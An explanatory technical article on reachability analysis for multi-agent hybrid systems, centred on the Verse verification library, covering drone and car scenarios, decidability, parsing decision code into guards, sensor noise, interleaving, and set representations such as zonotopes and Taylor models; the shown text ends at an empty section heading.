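# Reachability analysis of multi-agent hybrid systems with non-deterministic decision logic and uncertain initial conditions

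## What reachability analysis asks about a group of agents

Reachability analysis is a method for checking whether a system can ever enter a state that its designers consider unsafe. The analyst describes the system, gives a range of possible starting states and a time limit, and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach in that time. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe up to the time limit. The method suits systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, such as cars and aircraft. The problem becomes harder when several decision-makers share a road or an airspace, because each one's decisions depend on where the others are.

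In the paper that introduced the Python library *Verse*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe two drones that fly along three figure-eight tracks stacked vertically, with T0 at the top, T1 in the middle and T2 at the bottom. A drone that comes too close to another on its own track moves to the track above or below. On T1 both moves are allowed, and the rule does not determine which one the drone takes. The user supplies the starting positions as ranges, so they are uncertain too. The analysis covered four branches of the drones' decisions and proved three of them safe. In the fourth, the blue drone moves down to avoid the red one and the safety condition fails.

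### The two drones as a hybrid automaton

Each drone is an *agent*, a decision-making participant with its own state. Its continuous state is its position and velocity along three axes, six numbers in all. Its discrete state is its *mode*, which in Verse combines what the drone is doing with the track it is on. A drone in the mode ⟨Normal, T1⟩ is cruising on the middle track, and one in ⟨MoveUp, M10⟩ is climbing from T1 to T0. The modes of all agents together form the *global mode*, which for the two drones is the pair d = (d₁, d₂).

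Within a mode, the continuous state changes according to the *flow*, a function F(x, d, t) that returns the state t seconds after the agent was at x in mode d. Textbooks usually give the flow as a differential equation. Verse also accepts a black-box simulator, a program that the analysis can run without needing its code.

A change of mode is a *jump*. The *guard* G(d, d′) is the set of states from which the jump from d to d′ may happen. The guard for the jump from cruising to climbing contains the states in which another drone is close by on the same track. The guard for the jump back to cruising on T0 contains the states in which the drone's altitude is within 1 unit of that track. The *reset* R(d, d′) specifies how the jump changes the continuous state. The drones' resets change nothing, so a drone that decides to climb keeps its position and velocity at the jump. In a model of braking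 cars, by contrast, a jump into a mode called Stopped sets the speed to zero.

A *hybrid automaton* is a model that combines modes, a flow within each mode, and jumps with their guards and resets. It also needs an *initial set*, the set of all starting states considered possible. Verse users never write the automaton themselves, since the library extracts guards and resets from ordinary Python `if` statements and assignments. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026), a later article that gives the library a full formal semantics, proves that the runs of a scenario correspond exactly to the executions of its automaton, so results about the automaton also apply to the scenario the user described.

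### Ranges, choices and worst cases

In Verse, the initial set is a box, with a lower and an upper value for each continuous variable. In one script from the 2026 article, a car starts between 0 and 0.1 along the road and between −0.8 and 0.8 across it, with exact values for its other two variables. This box contains infinitely many states, and the real car starts in one of them.

The *decision logic*, the code that determines an agent's guards and resets, can add a different kind of uncertainty. It may be *non-deterministic*, meaning it allows more than one next step from the same state, as with the drone's choice between up and down. It can also leave the timing of a step open. In *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, Henzinger describes a thermostat whose heater may switch on as soon as the temperature falls below 19 degrees and must do so by 18. A modeller might leave a choice open because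 the designers have not made it yet, or because the agent is an aircraft that belongs to someone else.

Reachability analysis treats both kinds of uncertainty as worst cases. It considers every starting state in the box and every permitted choice, without assigning probabilities. Air traffic research has long used this approach. Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry's *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management* models an encounter between two aircraft as a game in which the second aircraft's speed or turning rate may take any value within known bounds. The first aircraft is safe only if it can keep its separation against the worst of those values. The paper contrasts this with methods that assume random measurement errors and compute a probability of collision.

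A probabilistic analysis computes how likely a system is to become unsafe, which requires more input than determining whether it can. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) computes the probability that a system enters its unsafe region within a given number of jumps. When some parameters are random and others are unknown, this probability depends on the values of the unknown ones, so the result is an interval that encloses all the possible probabilities. For the drones, the analysis would need a distribution over starting positions and the probability that the blue drone goes down instead of up, neither of which the decision code supplies.

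The worst-case approach does not need those figures, but it classifies a scenario as unsafe whether a collision can occur from half the starting positions in the box or from only one in a million.

### Safety as an empty intersection

An execution of a hybrid automaton is a sequence of stretches of flow joined by jumps. It begins in the initial set, each jump starts from a state inside the guard, and the next stretch begins wherever the reset puts the system. The *reachable set* is the set of all states in which some execution can end within the time limit, or *horizon*. An execution may stop at any moment, so this includes the states that the system merely passes through. Write Reach(d) for the reachable states in global mode d, and U(d) for the states that are unsafe in that mode. The system is safe if and only if

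Reach(d) ∩ U(d) = ∅ for every global mode d.

For the drones, U(d) might contain every state in which the two are less than 1 m apart along each of the three axes, an assertion that Li and colleagues use in a similar scenario. Each joint state gives the positions of both drones at the same instant, so their flight paths can cross without a violation as long as the drones pass the crossing at different times. The unsafe set may vary with the mode because the same physical state can be harmless in one mode and dangerous in another. For example, a speed that is fine for a car in Cruise may be too high for one that is changing lanes.

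Simulation cannot establish that the intersection is empty, because each simulation computes where the system goes from only one point of the initial set. Verse's `simulate` function follows every branch that the decision logic allows, so it covers the choice between up and down, but it still starts from a single state. Any finite number of runs leaves infinitely many points in the box of initial states untested, and a collision may begin at one of them.

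Within a single mode, neighbouring starting points often lead to neighbouring paths. Checking a fine enough grid of starting points is a sound method if there is a proven bound on how quickly paths drift apart, and some reachability tools work this way. Without such a bound, even a fine grid may not be enough, especially when the system has guards. Suppose that one starting point brings the drones just close enough to trigger the avoidance rule, and the point next to it just fails to. A drone climbs in the first run but flies on in the second, and the two runs end up a whole track apart. Scenario tools such as Scenic and the driving simulator CARLA rely on sampling and, as Li and colleagues note in 2026, give no guarantee of safety.

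*Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) describes reachability analysis as a generalization of numerical simulation that follows the same rules of flow and jump but applies them to all the states in a set at once. The exact reachable set, Reach(d), is usually too complicated to compute, so tools compute an *over-approximation*, R(d), which contains every state in Reach(d) and possibly more. The extra states don't invalidate a proof of safety, because if Reach(d) ⊆ R(d) and R(d) ∩ U(d) = ∅, then Reach(d) ∩ U(d) = ∅.

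The extra states do harm when R(d) and U(d) overlap, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system can never reach. The reported violation is then a *false alarm*. The set of all states is a valid over-approximation, but it cannot be used to prove safety. Frehse (2008), in course slides, accordingly asks for over-approximations that are conservative, efficient to compute with, and accurate enough to avoid too many false alarms. Simulation, by contrast, can prove the model unsafe with a single run that ends in a collision, but it cannot prove the model safe, however many runs end without one.

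### Why no tool can settle every case

No tool can compute Reach(d) exactly and for all time for every hybrid automaton. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998; first presented at a conference in 1995) shows which classes of hybrid automata have a decidable reachability problem and which do not. When the problem is undecidable, no algorithm stops with the right answer on every input.

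Their proof starts from two-counter machines, which are simple computers whose memory consists of two whole numbers that a program can increase, decrease and compare with zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether one halts. The proof constructs a hybrid automaton that simulates a given machine and encodes its two counts in continuous variables, so that the automaton's reachability problem has the same answer as the machine's halting problem. An algorithm that could always decide reachability would therefore also decide halting, so no such algorithm exists.

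Even simple continuous behaviour can make reachability undecidable. In a timed automaton, every continuous variable is a clock that runs at rate 1, and reachability is decidable. Adding one stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause, makes it undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues also identify a larger class of automata for which reachability is decidable. In these automata, the rate of each variable lies within a fixed interval in each mode, as when a water level falls at between 2 and 4 cm per second. The automaton must never compare two variables that have different flows, and whenever a variable's flow changes, the jump must give it a new value that does not depend on the old one.

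The drones satisfy neither restriction. Their avoidance rule compares the positions of two agents that may be moving differently, and when a drone begins to climb, the rule for its altitude changes but the drone keeps its current altitude. The decidability theorem therefore does not apply to this two-drone problem, though the problem may still be solvable.

Doyen and colleagues report that, for automata whose rates lie in intervals, reachability is undecidable even within a fixed total time, although it becomes decidable if no variable ever switches between rising and falling. The difficulty is that a finite period can contain any number of jumps, so practical tools also limit the number of steps. Verse advances by a fixed time step and stops after a set number of steps, and in 2023 it offered only this bounded form of analysis. A verdict of "safe" over a horizon of 40 seconds therefore does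 not cover later times.

Tools also approximate for a reason separate from undecidability, which is that they often cannot compute even a single step exactly. They can when all rates are constant or lie in fixed intervals, but generally not for the nonlinear motion of a real car or drone, where the computed set is already too large after one step. Over-approximation can also help a search terminate, because coarser sets stop producing new states sooner, but the lower precision causes more false alarms.

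### From hybrid automata to libraries for several agents

Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues introduced the hybrid automaton in *Hybrid Automata* (1993) as a generalization of the timed automaton. They knew that reachability was undecidable even for very restricted classes, and offered two procedures that give a correct answer if they stop but may run forever. In *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (1995), Alur, Courcoubetis and a larger group of colleagues set out a general framework for discrete programs that interact with an analog environment.

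HyTech was the first tool to compute reachable sets for automata with piecewise constant rates, though its fixed-size integers tended to overflow. PHAVer later took a similar approach but used exact arithmetic with integers of any size, and it handled academic benchmarks with up to 14 continuous variables. SpaceEx handled more than 100 variables for systems with linear differential equations, but it relies on floating-point calculations that do not formally guarantee soundness. Other tools, such as the theorem prover KeYmaera, construct logical proofs, often with human guidance, instead of computing reachable sets.

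The subject included systems with several participants almost from the start. Henzinger models a railway crossing as three automata, for the train, the gate and the controller, which interact through shared events such as "approach" and "lower". In the late 1990s, Tomlin and colleagues called their air traffic model a multi-agent hybrid control system. General-purpose tools lacked a convenient way to describe such groups, so users had to write how agents sense one another and the geometry of the road or airspace into the automaton's guards.

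More recent tools are closer to ordinary programming. Hylaa accepts models written in Python and JuliaReach accepts models in Julia, while DryVR combines a black-box simulator with a hand-written graph of modes. All three still treat the system as one set of equations or one global automaton. SceneChecker addressed scenarios with several agents, and Verse added decision logic in Python, with maps and sensors as separate components. Verse mostly uses older algorithms to propagate sets, including DryVR's. Li and colleagues describe the new part as the layer above these algorithms, which builds the joint automaton from agents that the user writes individually.

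## Turning each agent's decision code into a formal model

Before Verse can compute a reachable set, it has to build a hybrid automaton from the map, sensor and decision function for each agent that the user wrote. Li and colleagues (2026) explain this step with a straight two-lane road. The lanes run from x = 0 to x = 100, one along y = 0 and the other along y = 4. A car that comes up behind another in the first lane moves to the second.

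### What the map supplies

A car's continuous state is its position (x, y), speed and heading. Its mode, like a drone's, combines an *internal mode* (Cruise, SwitchLeft or SwitchRight) with a *track mode*, the kind of path it follows.

A *track* is a reference path that the car steers along, though its dynamics may cause it to deviate. The road has one straight track per lane and infinitely many lane-change tracks, because a car can start changing lanes anywhere. The map groups these tracks into four track modes. T0 and T1 are the two lanes, M01 covers every path from the first lane to the second, and M10 covers every path back.

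Formally, a map has four components: the finite set of track modes, the set of internal modes it permits, and two functions, Tk and Nx. Tk turns a position and a track mode into one particular path. For M01 and a car at (w₁, w₂), the path is

(4s + w₁ − w₂, 4s), with s running from 0 to 1.

A car at (10, 0) gets a path that ends at (14, 4). A car at (10, 0.5), slightly off the lane's centre, gets a path from (9.5, 0) to (13.5, 4), which passes through the car's position at s = 1/8.

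Nx, the next-mode function, gives the new track mode when an agent changes its internal mode. For the two-lane road it has these values:

| Current track mode | Current internal mode | Chosen internal mode | New track mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Cruise | SwitchLeft | M01 |
| T1 | Cruise | SwitchRight | M10 |
| T0 or M10 | any | Cruise | T0 |
| T1 or M01 | any | Cruise | T1 |

Nx is a *partial* function, so it has no value for some inputs. For example, it has no value when a car in the first lane chooses SwitchRight, because there is no lane on that side. The automaton allows a jump only where Nx has a value, so the car cannot make this change whatever its decision code outputs. Three internal modes and four track modes make twelve combinations, but a car that starts out cruising in a lane can only ever be in four of them.

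This arrangement lets the same decision code run on different roads. Verse's *Maps* documentation describes two helper functions for the code to call: one returns the new track mode, and the other tests whether a change exists. For road networks in the standard OpenDRIVE format, an importer fills in these rules automatically. In the 2023 semantics by Li and colleagues, the joint guard did not include the map, so the formal definition did not rule out a change to a missing lane. The 2026 semantics made the map's restriction part of the definition of a jump.

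### From `if` statements to guards and resets

In simplified form, the decision logic for the two-lane road looks like this:

```python
if ego.mode == Cruise and same_track(ego, other):
    if 6 < other.x - ego.x < 8 and map.has_track(ego, SwitchLeft):
        next.mode = SwitchLeft
        next.track = map.next_track(ego, SwitchLeft)
if ego.mode == SwitchLeft and ego.y >= 2.5:
    next.mode = Cruise
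    next.track = map.next_track(ego, Cruise)
```

Here `ego` is the agent that makes the decision and `next` is its state after the jump. According to Verse's *Parser* documentation, the parser walks through this function and stores an expression for each variable, rather than running the code normally to compute a number. For an assignment inside an `if`, it records the new value with the condition. It combines nested conditions with "and" and negates the condition for an `else` branch. Each variable then has a list of possible values and the condition for each.

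From this list Verse reads off the jumps. The modes in a condition determine where a jump starts, and the modes in the assignments determine where it ends. Conditions on continuous variables become the guard, and assignments to continuous variables become the reset. The code above yields two jumps for a car that starts in the first lane:

- From (Cruise, T0) to (SwitchLeft, M01), with the guard that the other car is also on T0 and 6 < x_other − x_ego < 8.
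- From (SwitchLeft, M01) to (Cruise, T1), with the guard y ≥ 2.5.

The car thus goes back to cruising a little past the midpoint between the lanes and covers the remaining distance by steering along T1. Neither block assigns a continuous variable, so both resets leave position, speed and heading unchanged. *Parallelization and Incremental Algorithms in the Verse Hybrid System Verification Library* (Zhu, 2023) includes a reset that does change a continuous variable. A car at an intersection has a timer that must reach 1 before the car may react to traffic, and starting a lane change sets the timer back to 0.

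During the analysis, the constraint solver Z3 checks whether any state in the current set satisfies a guard. This works only if each guard is a single expression, so Verse accepts a small part of Python: arithmetic, comparisons, logical operators, simple functions and `if` statements. It does not allow loops or calls to numerical libraries such as NumPy. Verse's troubleshooting guide also advises against `else` and `elif`.

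### Rules about any number of neighbours

The code above mentions one other car. A rule for traffic has to work for any number of them, and since loops are unavailable, Verse offers Python's `any` and `all` instead. Suppose three other cars are on the road and the rule tests whether any of them is close. Verse replaces the test with

close(ego, car₁) ∨ close(ego, car₂) ∨ close(ego, car₃),

where ∨ means "or". With `all`, the same three tests are joined by "and". The scenario has a fixed number of agents, so the expansion always ends. Geometrically, `any` makes the guard a union of sets, one for each neighbour, and `all` makes it an intersection.

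A union may not be convex, which is a problem for tools that require convex guards. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, a rule might make a vehicle brake when at least one vehicle ahead is within 18 m. In one state, car A is 10 m ahead and car B is 50 m ahead, and in another the distances are swapped. Both states satisfy the rule, but halfway between them both cars are 30 m ahead, so the rule does not apply.

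Li and colleagues had this problem when they rebuilt a model of a line of braking vehicles for JuliaReach. They had to replace the rule with separate jumps, one for each vehicle that could trigger it, which gave the joint automaton 351 jumps for four vehicles. A modeller who notices that the vehicles never overtake needs to consider only the one directly in front, which reduces the number to 189.

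### When two conditions hold at once

The drones from the previous section choose between moving up and down through two consecutive `if` statements with the same condition. The first sets the new mode to MoveDown and the second sets it to MoveUp. In ordinary Python, both blocks would run and the second assignment would overwrite the first, so the drone would always climb. Verse instead treats each block as a separate jump and follows both.

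The model therefore allows more behaviors than the code does when it runs as plain Python. If the analysis finds both branches safe, the drone that always climbs is safe too. However, a violation in the downward branch may be one that this function would never produce, and it matters only if the two blocks represent a real choice between climbing and descending.

The two conditions can differ. Zhu's intersection car may move left or right if there is a lane on that side with no other car close by. It has two possible jumps when both neighbouring lanes are free, and at most one when it is in the leftmost lane or one side is occupied. The number of possible jumps therefore depends on the map and the positions of the other cars.

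### Sensors that return sets

Each agent in Verse gets information about the others through a *sensor*, a function that takes the state of the whole scenario and returns what the agent may observe. The default sensor gives access to everything, but a user can replace it with one that supplies less. If it supplies only the distance to the other car, for example, the decision code may not use that car's speed. An agent is *I/O compatible* if its decision code needs only variables that its sensor supplies, and Verse checks this when it assembles the scenario.

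The 2026 semantics uses a *set-valued sensor*, which returns every observation that the noise could produce. If a distance reading is known only to within a range, the sensor might return all values from 10 to 12 m. A jump may happen if at least one of these observations satisfies the guard. Write Sᵢ(y) for the set of observations available to agent i in scenario state y, restricted to the variables its code uses, and Gᵢ(d, d′) for its guard. The condition is

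Sᵢ(y) ∩ Gᵢ(d, d′) ≠ ∅.

On the two-lane road, a car changes lane when it observes a gap between 6 and 8 m. If the observed gap can be off by up to 0.5 m either way, the jump is possible for any true gap between 5.5 and 8.5 m. For example, the car could observe a true gap of 5.7 m as 6.1 m and change lane, or as 5.5 m and stay in its lane. Noise therefore adds another non-deterministic choice, which tends to enlarge the computed sets. If a reset uses the observed values, a single state may also have several successors, one for each observation that satisfies the guard.

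All this relies on a correct sensor function. During verification, a sensor receives intervals instead of single values and must return intervals that contain every possible observation. Verse's *Sensor* documentation includes a toy example that computes the distance between two cars from the ranges of their positions. Its formula works when the observing car is in front. But if the observing car is behind, at x between 0 and 1, and the other car is at x between 10 and 11 with equal y, the true distance is between 9 and 11, while the code returns 11 as the lower bound and 9 as the upper bound. A guard check on such an interval could miss a jump that the real car can make, which would make a "safe" verdict unreliable.

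### One automaton for all the agents

The joint automaton's continuous state is the list of all the agents' continuous states, so two cars with four continuous variables each give a joint state with eight. While the global mode stays the same, all the agents follow their own flows in parallel.

Agents jump one at a time, which is called *interleaving*. The automaton can go from global mode d to d′ if exactly one agent changes its mode, some observation available to that agent satisfies its guard, and Nx permits the change. The reset then applies only to that agent. If two agents react at the same instant, their reactions are modeled as two jumps, in either order, with no time between them.

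Theorem 4.1 in the 2026 article establishes that a scenario's runs correspond exactly to its automaton's executions. Li and colleagues define a *run* without reference to the automaton, as a series of stretches, each δ seconds long, during which all agents follow their flows. At the end of a stretch, one agent jumps based on an observation that its sensor could return, and the others continue from where they are. The theorem holds for every δ when every agent is I/O compatible and also *map compatible*, which means that the map offers every change the agent's code can propose.

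The proof matches each scenario state with the automaton state that lists the same values side by side. This matching is one-to-one, so comparing single steps is enough. The flows agree because the automaton's flow is defined as the agents' flows running in parallel, and the jumps agree because a jump in a run requires the same conditions as the joint guard. Induction then extends the result to sequences of any length.

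Both compatibility conditions are needed. If the code tests the other car's speed but the sensor supplies only a distance, the guard contains a variable without a value, so it does not define a set of states. If the code outputs SwitchRight from the first lane, the guard refers to a change for which Nx has no value.

The theorem starts from agents that already have guards and resets, so it does not cover the parser that extracts them from Python. It also takes the flow as given, so it does not cover how well the simulator matches the real car. Taken literally, its definition of a run is narrower than what Verse computes, because it requires some agent to jump after every full time step. A car that cruises for ten time steps while no agent changes mode therefore has no run with that step length. Verse handles such steps routinely, and Zhu groups them together until the next jump to save time.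 Allowing steps without a jump in both definitions would fix the mismatch, and the same proof would work.

### Does the order of simultaneous jumps matter?

Since the automaton moves one agent at a time, the result might depend on which agent goes first. Proposition 4.2 states that the order does not matter if no agent's reset changes a variable that another agent observes. Suppose agents i and j can both jump from the same state. If i goes first, its reset changes nothing that j observes, so j's guard still holds and its reset gives the same result. The same argument applies if j goes first. Both orders therefore lead to the same state as a simultaneous jump.

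The condition fails if, for example, a car's speed drops to zero at a jump and the car behind it bases its decision on that speed. The car behind then reacts to either the old speed or the new one, depending on which car's jump comes first, and Verse explores both orders.

The proposition has a gap, however. Resets change only continuous variables, but a jump also changes the agent's mode, and the proof does not consider guards that depend on another agent's mode. The drones' avoidance rule is such a guard, since it applies only to drones on the same track. Suppose both drones are on T1 and close enough to react. Their resets change nothing, so the proposition's condition holds. If the red drone climbs first, its track mode becomes M10, so the drones no longer share a track mode and the blue drone's guard fails. If the blue drone goes first, the red one stays on T1. A simultaneous jump would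 take both drones off T1, and neither order leads to that state.

The proposition must therefore also require that one agent's jump leaves unchanged any mode that another agent observes. The missing case matters for safety because two real drones that detect each other at the same moment might both climb and stay dangerously close. An interleaved model with this avoidance rule omits that manoeuvre, so proving the model safe does not rule it out for real drones.

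### Urgent and permissive jumps

A guard alone doesn't determine whether a jump must happen. An *urgent* jump must happen as soon as its guard holds, while a *permissive* jump can be delayed. The jump that switches on the heater in Henzinger's thermostat is permissive.

When Li and colleagues compared Verse with JuliaReach on a three-lane road, the result depended on whether jumps were urgent. In this scenario, a car changes lane when it is between 3 and 5 m behind a slower one. If the jump is urgent, the car changes lane as soon as the gap shrinks to 5 m, but if it is permissive, the car can keep cruising until the gap is below 3 m, where the guard no longer holds and the car can't change lane. The JuliaReach model without urgency contained this behaviour, and the analysis reported a collision. With urgency included, both tools found the scenario safe.

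The collision came from an error in the model, which allowed a car not to follow its avoidance rule. It was not a false alarm in the sense of the previous section, because the model could reach it and a more precise computation would have found it too. A real controller falls between the two kinds of jump, since it checks the gap at intervals. It will change lane in time if it checks at least once while the gap shrinks from 5 to 3 m.

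Hybrid automata usually express urgency through an *invariant*, a condition that must hold while the system stays in a mode. To force the lane change, the invariant for cruising must exclude gaps between 3 and 5 m. This leaves two separate regions, below 3 m and above 5 m, whose union is not convex. A modeller can drop the lower region if the car always approaches from further back, but must check this for each scenario.

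Li and colleagues describe urgency as a property of Verse's semantics that they had to add by hand to the JuliaReach models. It is less clear where Verse enforces it. The proof of Theorem 4.1 sets every invariant to "true", which never forces a jump. According to the parser documentation, a variable's old value remains possible even when the condition for a new one holds, which by itself would make jumps optional. Verse's troubleshooting guide, however, describes jumps that happen immediately, before time continues. Anyone whose safety argument depends on urgency would do well to check on a small scenario first that Verse enforces it.

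Immediate jumps can also cause infinite loops. Suppose a drone's rule is to enter the mode Up whenever its altitude is at most 50, regardless of its current mode. The jump takes no time and leaves the altitude unchanged, so the condition still holds afterward and Verse repeats the jump forever. Adding a condition that the drone is not already in Up prevents this. Two rules that switch an agent back and forth between modes cause the same kind of loop.

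### What the model cannot express

In Verse, each agent's flow depends only on its own state and mode. Agents influence each other only at jumps, through what they observe. Many real vehicles also interact between jumps. In a platoon, for instance, a following truck may continuously adjust its acceleration based on its distance to the truck in front. Verse cannot express such a controller if the trucks are separate agents. A modeller could in principle treat both trucks as one agent with a joint flow, but would then have to write their combined motion and decisions by hand.

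A fixed margin of error oversimplifies perception. A camera with a neural network may locate a nearby car well and a distant one badly, and its errors may change with the light or the weather. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sensor functions do not fully capture such errors. A sensor function receives the whole state, so it could return a wider range for more distant cars, but it is difficult to prove that the range is wide enough. Li and colleagues plan to use *perception contracts*, which are formal guarantees about the output of a neural network that estimates the system's state. These contracts would also help identify the operating conditions under which a vision-based controller keeps the system stable.

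The remaining obstacle is decision logic without readable conditions, such as a neural network that decides when a car changes lane. Verse's parser needs conditions that it can turn into guards, and a call to a trained network contains none. Moving the network into the flow doesn't work either, because the flow has no access to the other cars. Verse can handle a neural network that only steers within a mode, because the flow can be any simulator, including one that recomputes its commands many times a second without changing mode. The drones in Verse's own examples fly with such a network.

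Separate methods for such systems analyse the neural network itself. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues published *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* in 2020, with a journal version in 2022. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) cites that work and covers agents with memory. Its requirements are written in linear temporal logic, a language for properties such as "this never happens" and "this eventually happens". There is also a regular competition for neural-controller tools. *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports on the category for closed-loop systems, in which a network controls a system and receives the resulting state as its next input. A related competition tests networks on their own.

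Verse's maps and agents could still work with a policy learned by a neural network if someone replaced the policy with a more permissive rule. The rule would have to allow every manoeuvre the network might choose in a given situation, and would probably allow some it would never choose. If someone proves that the rule covers all of the network's choices and the agents are safe under the rule, then they are also safe under the network.

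## Moving a set of initial states forward in time

The joint automaton describes how the agents move from any one state, but verification requires moving the whole initial set forward in time. The *continuous post* operation does this by taking a set of states S, a mode d and a duration δ, and returning F(x, d, δ) for every x in S. A *reachability engine* is an algorithm that computes this set or an over-approximation of it.

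An engine must also cover the states the system passes through during the step. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s and starts between x = 0 and x = 0.5 m. After 0.1 seconds it is between 1 and 1.5 m, but during the step it can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5 m, so the engine has to return this longer range. The sequence of such sets over successive time intervals is the *reachtube*.

In 2023, Li and colleagues supplied Verse with three engines: DryVR, NeuReach and mixed monotonicity. Users can add any other engine that returns the reachtube as a list of boxes, each with the time interval it covers. Since the agents' flows are independent, an engine can handle one agent at a time.

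### Four ways to store a set

No computer can list infinitely many states, so an engine stores a shape that contains them. Four shapes are common in this field:

| Shape | Definition | Exact after a rotation? | Exact after a flat cut? | Can be curved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | a lower and an upper limit for each variable | Rarely | Only if the cut is parallel to a side | No |
| Zonotope | c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1 | Yes | Rarely | No |
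| Star set | the same sum, with linear constraints on the αᵢ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taylor model | a polynomial in r₁, …, rₘ, each between −1 and 1, plus a small box | Yes, apart from the small box | Rarely | Yes |

A car that starts between 0 and 1 m and drives at an unknown constant speed between 10 and 12 m/s will be between 20 and 25 m after 2 seconds. A box with these ranges bounds position and speed separately, so it leaves out the fact that faster cars are further ahead. For example, it includes a car at 20 m with a speed of 12 m/s, which is impossible because that car would have started at −4 m.

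A zonotope can record the link between position and speed. The centre is c = (22.5, 11), and the two *generators* are g₁ = (0.5, 0) and g₂ = (2, 1). Their coefficients, α₁ and α₂, stand for the unknown starting position and the unknown speed. Since g₂ changes position and speed together, the zonotope contains exactly the states the car can reach. After another 2 seconds of driving, the centre is (44.5, 11) and g₂ is (4, 1), and the zonotope is still exact.

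Guards are hard to handle with zonotopes. If the car changes lane only after it has passed 23 m, the states that can jump are those with 0.5α₁ + 2α₂ ≥ 0.5. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre and this set is not, so the engine has to enclose the set in a larger zonotope. A star set avoids this by storing the inequality alongside the generators.

The possible positions of a turning vehicle can form a curved set, which convex sets such as zonotopes and star sets can only overestimate. For example, a car moving at 10 m/s whose heading is uncertain by 0.2 radians either way will be somewhere on an arc after one second. Any convex set that contains the arc also contains the straight line between its ends, which lies 0.2 m behind the middle of the arc. A Taylor model can represent the curve. If the heading is written as 0.2r, with r between −1 and 1, the position in metres is (10 −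 0.2r², 2r), plus a remainder of less than 0.014 m in each direction.

### Why repeated boxing inflates a set

Ignoring the link between two variables is sometimes harmless. If an engine encloses the constant-speed car's states after 2 seconds in a box and moves that box forward by another 2 seconds, it gets positions from 40 to 49 m, which is the true range. The error grows when the motion keeps converting one variable into another. A car that steers back to the centre of its lane converts sideways offset into sideways speed, and if it overshoots, it converts that speed back into offset. Its state circles a point in the plane of these two variables, as a pendulum's does.

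Take a square of states in which both variables lie between −1 and 1, and let the flow rotate it by 45° per step. The half-width of the box then develops as follows:

| Total rotation | Tightest box around the true set | Box when the engine boxes at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 1 | 2 |
| 180° | 1 | 4 |
| 360° | 1 | 16 |

The first step turns the square into a diamond with corners 1.41 from the centre, and the box around the diamond has twice the square's area. The second step rotates this box instead of the diamond, so the area doubles again. After a full turn every state is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times the original area.

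Shorter steps make the box grow more over a full turn. A step of angle θ (up to 90°) multiplies the width by cos θ + sin θ, so 360 steps of 1° multiply it by about 480. As the steps shrink towards zero, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. Damping counteracts it because the flow contracts the set as it rotates, but the box stays bounded only if the contraction rate is at least as high as the rotation rate in radians per second.

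Zonotopes avoid the wrapping effect in this example because the engine rotates the generators, which return to their starting values after eight steps. With nonlinear motion, zonotopes need approximation too. The engine stores the error from each step as additional generators and has to merge some from time to time to keep their number manageable.

### Engines that work from equations

CORA and JuliaReach, the two tools that Li and colleagues compare with Verse, need the differential equations of the motion. CORA mostly represents sets as zonotopes. It can approximate a nonlinear equation near the current set with a linear one and add a bound on the error, or use a polynomial when the linear approximation is too inaccurate.

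JuliaReach uses Taylor models for nonlinear systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), from an annual friendly competition for verification tools, describes how JuliaReach carries out each step. It first expands the solution as a polynomial in time, whose coefficients are polynomials in the deviation from the central starting state. This expansion has no guarantee yet, so JuliaReach adds a trial remainder and substitutes the enlarged solution into the integral form of the equation. If the result lies inside the enlarged solution, the true solutions do too. Otherwise, JuliaReach enlarges the remainder or shortens the step and tries again. It also rounds its interval calculations outward, so the final set is guaranteed to contain the solutions of the equations.

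*Mixed monotonicity*, the only one of Verse's three engines that needs equations, finds a box by simulating a single system with twice as many variables. It applies to equations of the form ẋ = f(x, w), where w is a disturbance with known limits. Li and colleagues illustrate it in 2023 with

ẋ₁ = x₁(1.1 + w₁ − x₁ − 0.1x₂)
ẋ₂ = x₂(4 + w₂ − 3x₁ − x₂),

where w₁ and w₂ lie between −0.1 and 0.1. As long as both variables are positive, each slows the growth of the other. The lowest possible growth of x₁ therefore combines the lowest w₁ with the highest x₂, and the highest growth combines the highest w₁ with the lowest x₂. With l for the lower limits and u for the upper ones, the doubled system is

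l̇₁ = l₁(1.0 − l₁ − 0.1u₂)
u̇₁ = u₁(1.2 − u₁ − 0.1l₂)
l̇₂ = l₂(3.9 − 3u₁ − l₂)
u̇₂ = u₂(4.1 − 3l₁ − u₂).

The rule for where to substitute each limit is called the *decomposition function*. If both variables start between 0.3 and 2, the lower and upper limits of x₁ initially change at rates of 0.15 and −1.66, and those of x₂ at −0.72 and 2.4. The range of x₁ therefore begins to narrow, while that of x₂ widens.

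No state can leave the box. A state could leave through the side x₁ = l₁ only if its x₁ fell faster than l₁. But on that side, w₁ is at least −0.1 and x₂ is at most u₂, so x₁ changes at a rate of at least l̇₁. The same argument works for the other three sides.

In the long run, the limits settle at about 0.84 and 1.16 for x₁ and 0.43 and 1.57 for x₂. Constant disturbances can bring the real system to each of these four values, so no smaller box would be correct. The box still has the weakness described above, because it does not record that the disturbances that push x₁ up to 1.16 also push x₂ down to 0.43.

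The guarantee covers every starting state and every disturbance within the limits, including disturbances that change over time. It depends on an accurate simulation of the doubled system and a correct decomposition function, which Verse users have to derive by hand. The method works much better for some systems than for others. For the rotating square, each variable's width grows at a rate proportional to the other's width, so the box grows by a factor of 535 in one turn. Boxing the set after every step approaches the same factor as the steps get smaller.

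### DryVR: learning how fast paths separate

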